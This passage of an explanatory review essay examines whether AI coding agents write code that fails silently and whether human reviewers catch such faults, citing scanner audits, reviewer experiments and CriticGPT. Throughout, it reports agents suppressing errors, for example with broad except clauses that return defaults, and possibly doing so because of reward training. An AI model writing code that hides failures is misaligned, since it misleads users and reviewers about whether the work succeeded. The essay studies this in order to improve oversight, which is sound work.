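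Ordinary testing does little to correct the habit, because tests seldom run the code that handles errors. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that agents submitted to real projects and found that tests missed 81% of the new lines in Python's `try` blocks and their handlers, and 86% in Java. Coverage of new assignments was only somewhat better in Python, where tests missed 63%, but much better in Java, where they missed 16%. The Java figure for error handling is based on only 43 lines.

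### The AIRA comparison of AI-written and human code

Parris built a scanner, AIRA, that searches source code for 13 patterns that can conceal a failure, such as reporting success after a failed save. Two further checks need a person. The idea came from six company systems written with AI help, where the scanner flagged 4,120 instances in 1,643 files. That audit had no human-written code for comparison, so Parris followed it with two comparisons on public code.

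In the larger one, Parris matched 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 human-written files by language and size. The table shows how many findings per file the scanner rated as high severity.

| Language | AI-attributed files | Human files | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| All | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |

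The clearest difference was in exception handling, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Several other checks gave similar counts for both, and the human files had more findings for unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80). A scanner biased against AI code would probably not give such mixed results.

The size of the gap is less certain. An earlier comparison of 300 files per group found a ratio of 1.32, and roughly equal rates in Python. In that sample, one file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript, so a single file can move these averages a lot. The rate for AI files also rose from 0.267 to 0.435 between the two samples, although both came from the same collection of agents' work. Parris did not match the files by purpose, and code that makes network requests needs more error handling than code that sorts a list.

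Parris also had a language model, MiniMax-M2, review some of the company code. In two files, the scanner reported seven and eight failed checks, but the model passed the code on all of them. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook hidden errors when reviewing code as well as when writing it. But the scanner applies fixed rules and never runs the program, so the result could equally mean that some of its findings were harmless.

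The audit reasonably supports the claim that agents suppress errors more often than human programmers do. It cannot show that newer models do so more than older ones, because it does not compare them. It also does not identify training on rewards as the cause. Models may also suppress errors because they learn from human code full of broad `except` clauses, or because some instructions ask for code that never crashes.

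### Why silent failures may only seem more common

A crash can hide a logic error. Without the `try`, the misspelled median function stops with a `NameError` on every list, so nobody learns that it would also get lists of even length wrong. If a newer model spells `ordered` correctly but still returns the larger middle value, it has removed one fault and added none, though to the user a silent failure seems to have replaced a loud one.

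Complaints about language models themselves show a similar pattern. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted problems that people reported when running open models on their own computers. For the original Qwen, crashes made up 59.6% of reports and incorrect behaviour 20.8%. For the later Qwen2.5, incorrect behaviour had risen to 40.1% and was almost as common as crashes. The study's explanation is that once the easy problems were gone, the remaining users were more likely to run into the hard ones. These reports concern the software that runs the models, so they bear on AI-written code only by analogy. They also depend on who uses a model and who reports problems, as do programmers' impressions that their assistants have got worse.

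### What to measure in successive models

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same tasks to several generations of models and counting failures per 100 tasks, not as shares of all failures. They would save each model's first draft before it was run and the final version after a repair loop. Hidden tests would have to check values, because a statistically wrong program can run without errors and a model's own tests may contain the same mistake as its code. Some tasks should be impossible, as Twiss's was, because a column or file is missing, so that the correct response is to stop and report the problem.

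| Explanation | First drafts from newer models | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | No increase in silent failures | Silent share rises, but their number does not |
| Training | More hidden errors, especially on impossible tasks | The extra hidden errors remain |
| Perception | No increase in silent failures | No increase, although complaints grow |

More than one row could be true at once, and the counts would show how much each contributes. A rise in hidden errors in first drafts would not establish the cause, because successive models differ in more than their rewards. Parris suggests comparing a model before and after training on human feedback. A better-controlled test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for any output in the right format and the other only for correct values, or for an error when the data are missing. If the first copy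 learned to write `except Exception: return 0` and the second did not, the reward would be the cause.

To test whether perception has changed, reviewers could inspect equal numbers of programs from older and newer models without knowing which model wrote each one. If they found no more silent failures in the newer code, but users of the newer models complained more about such failures, then what people notice would have changed.

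## Whether human reviewers catch wrong logic in AI-written code

On most software projects, a programmer or an agent submits a change as a pull request, and somebody else reads it before it joins the main program. Rejecting a change that crashes takes almost no skill, because the automatic test run prints the traceback and many projects block the change at that point. The reviewer doesn't need to understand what the code is supposed to compute.

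A median function that mishandles lists of even length still runs, so no error message points the reviewer to the bug. The reviewer has to recall the rule for such lists and notice that the code breaks it, which means reconstructing part of the specification from memory or from the original request. Each line looks sensible on its own, so a reviewer who only checks line by line will approve the function.

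### Why plausible code may get too much trust

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with a model's code than when they work without a model. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change won't work. Spinellis calls this a control gate. When an agent writes the change and the tests pass, the gate is gone, and a reviewer can approve code they mistakenly believe they understand. The code looks right even when it is wrong, because a model builds it from likely continuations. This plausibility and automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less than one should, reinforce each other.

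The evidence for this comes from outside programming. Spinellis cites the Dunning–Kruger effect and the illusion of explanatory depth as evidence of the mistaken belief. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, people with little skill overestimate their ability because judging a performance takes the same skill. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people generally think they understand mechanisms in far more depth than they do. In the original study, researchers tested how well students could explain devices such as can openers and photocopiers.

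As evidence of automation bias, Spinellis cites a study of several critical fields in which people accepted wrong suggestions and overlooked problems that the automation had not dealt with. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and omission, and mentions a systematic review that found errors of commission when software gave clinicians wrong advice. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. This is worrying for code that fails silently, because just finding the mistake takes effort.

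The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a model's mistakes are harder to see than a person's. Spinellis argues that people err in many different ways and that a second person who thinks differently will often notice, but doesn't compare human mistakes with a model's. An experienced programmer's logic error can also look plausible.

There is also some evidence that programmers spend longer reviewing code when they believe a model wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, by about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage. However, their eyes moved in jumps of the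 same length with or without the label, which suggests that they did not read the labelled code more closely.

Reviewers' expectations also affected what they looked for. One test manager trusted models to get the logic right and expected mainly quality problems, an expectation that leaves a reviewer poorly prepared to catch a silent failure. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not count how many people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

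### An experiment with silent and visible faults

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, counted silent faults separately from visible ones. Thirty-six Python users each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but violated a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

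Participants could edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They could not move on until the checks passed, so a visible failure stopped even a careless participant. The checks did not catch silent faults, and participants fixed only 28 of 71 of them (39%).

| Participants or situation | Silent faults fixed |
|---|---|
| Beginners (6 people) | 16.7% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39.1% |
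| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57.1% |
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 |
| Second round | 18 of 35 |
| Task straight after a visible failure | 12 of 24 |
| One correct task in between | 1 of 11 |

Participants may have improved in the second round because of practice, or because of the results they saw after the first. A visible failure seems to have made people more careful only briefly, though the last row comes from just six people.

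In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault remained, the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is not much use as a warning sign. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. The sixteen people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although part of the difference must be the time the repair took.

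The 39% is not a general detection rate, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and the participants were mostly intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar code. But the tasks were short and participants had easy access to all the requirements, advantages that many reviewers don't have.

### Judging a one-line rule about the code

If reading whole programs is too hard, people could instead review a short statement of what the code must do, as supporters of formal specification suggest. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each saw ten short functions, each with an assertion about its result written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They could assume the functions were correct and had to decide whether each assertion described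 its function properly. All the wrong assertions had faulty logic, not faulty syntax.

The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. With equal numbers of each, an assertion that a programmer approved had about a 59% chance of being right:

0.739 / (0.739 + 0.510) ≈ 0.59.

In the worst case, the function returns the sorted elements that two lists share, without repeats, but the wrong assertion keeps repeats from the first list. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion requires `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of the people who saw the wrong assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

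A written explanation of the assertion did not help overall. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people felt more confident, but their accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% with no explanation. That drop could be chance, since the statistically clear difference was between incomplete and complete explanations, but it is still a reason not to rely on an agent's summary of its own work.

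Experience made no measurable difference in this experiment, but advanced programmers did better in the one by Dissanayake and colleagues. That experiment had only seven advanced participants, so it is unclear how much the disagreement means. Neither experiment included human-written faults, so neither tests Spinellis's claim that a model's faults are harder to spot.

### Figures from companies that sell tools

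Outside the laboratory, the most quoted figures come from companies that profit from the problem. In *Our new report* (2025), CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI authorship with 150 that did not. It counted 10.83 problems per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human one. Logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI group, at 194 per 100 pull requests according to Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article CodeRabbit sponsored. That implies about 111 per 100 human pull requests.

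CodeRabbit acknowledges that some of the supposedly human pull requests may contain AI-written code, which would probably make the true gap larger. But the company counted problems per pull request, not per line, so the AI group would look worse if its changes were longer. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that size explained most of the apparent differences in quality between agents. CodeRabbit also contradicts itself on AI code's error handling. The report describes nearly twice as many gaps in error handling, while the sponsored article describes AI-assisted changes as almost twice as likely to check for errors.

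None of this measures what reviewers catch. But if AI-assisted pull requests contain roughly 75% more logic errors than other pull requests, reviewers who catch the same share in both would still miss roughly 75% more in the AI-assisted ones.

Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid the research firm Coleman Parkes to carry out a survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). It covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, according to Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026). The survey also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the team fully understands it.

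If that last figure is accurate, the control gate is failing, but it is unclear how an executive would know that figure. The 81% has no comparable figure for human-written code. It also seems likely to reflect obvious failures, such as outages, more than silent ones.

Agents' code changes often have no record of human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had none. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), other agents alone reviewed 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests that received a review, and people alone reviewed 8.08%. Maintainers may read a change without commenting, so fewer changes may go unread than these records show. A human detection rate of 39% or 49% applies only to changes that someone reads.

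### What a human reviewer can add

The main argument for human reviewers is their knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes functions with planted bugs that are wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days instead of the actual number of days. Another called for aircraft maintenance only when both the hours and the flight cycles passed a limit, though either should have been enough. Depending on the field and the model, AI reviewers found anywhere from none to all of these bugs. An insurance specialist might spot the first one at once, but that is only a reasonable guess, since the experiments used just five functions each and did not test any people. Still, it suggests that experiments with reviewers who are new to the code underestimate how well someone who has worked on the project for years would do.

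Reviewers can also ask for the prompt that produced the code. Seven participants in Khojah and colleagues' experiment treated the prompt in the label as a requirement and compared the code with it. If the prompt were only "a median function", it would not cover even-length lists, but the reviewer would at least know which rule to look up.

Asking reviewers for a worked example should help more. Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, they used an input on which it would fail. Of the 12 judgments that involved intuition, 7 were mistaken. But people mostly looked for a counterexample after they had become suspicious, so requiring a worked example in every review might catch faults that don't look suspicious. For the median function, the reviewer would write down the expected answer for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` before running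 the code. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. Zhou's model judge improved similarly when it had to solve the problem first.

Small changes are easier to review, at least according to nearly everyone who gives advice on the subject. Some indirect support comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a tool that sends several agents to look for bugs in each pull request. The tool reported an average of 0.5 issues on changes under 50 lines and 7.5 on changes over 1,000 lines. That is at least 10 per 1,000 lines for the small changes and at most 7.5 for the large ones, even though large changes get more agents. (Large changes may also contain more routine code, with less to find.)

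Anthropic's main figures for its code review tool concern its own staff. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before the tool to 54% afterwards. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would have missed it. In another, it found that existing code was silently wiping a store of encryption keys. Approving changes is still a person's job.

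These figures come from the company that makes the tool, and they count comments rather than faults caught. Engineers who trust the tool may also accept its findings without checking them, so few would be marked incorrect. The announcement contains no estimate of how many faults the tool missed.

Independent evidence on whether AI review tools help people is less encouraging. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews from a language model. The reviews changed where the developers focused, and they found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that a company's employees left 26.2% of an earlier tool's comments unaddressed. One respondent worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already found everything and overlook problems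 it had missed.

### A trial of people and models together

OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments come closest to a direct comparison. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and had other contractors review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. The models still caught more bugs than the reviewers did, which McAleese and colleagues attribute mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

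Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. These reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer imaginary bugs. The contractors mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments and less often added problems it had missed. The experiment did not separate silent faults from crashes, and the code was short, so it would need repeating with current agents.

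A little arithmetic shows what a new trial should measure. Let *m* be the share of faults that the model flags, *a* the share of those correct flags that the person accepts, and *h* the share of unflagged faults that the person finds alone. Together they catch

*am* + (1 − *m*)*h*,

which is more than the model's *m* only if (1 − *m*)*h* is greater than (1 − *a*)*m*. Suppose the model flags 60% of faults and the person accepts 95% of its correct flags. If the person also finds 40% of the rest, the pair catches 73%. If a clean report from the model makes the person careless and *h* falls to 5%, the pair catches 59%, slightly less than the model alone.

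So the trial should give the same programs to several randomly assigned groups:

- people alone
- the model alone
- people who see the model's comments from the start
- people who record their own verdict before seeing the model's comments
- two people working independently, and two separate reviews by the model

Comparing the last two groups would show whether a mixed team does better because people and models notice different things, or only because the code got a second look. The test set should include faults that current models made and many correct programs, and faults that throw errors should be counted separately from those that don't. Some reviewers should know the project well. Researchers would record the faults caught, the correct programs rejected and the cost, since a team could be worth using just because it rejects fewer correct programs.

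The faults that the model misses would be the most informative. If reviewers who had seen the model's comments found fewer of these faults than reviewers working alone, that would be direct evidence of automation bias in code review. If reviewers who recorded their own verdict before seeing the comments found as many as those working alone, changing the order of the review would be enough to avoid this bias.
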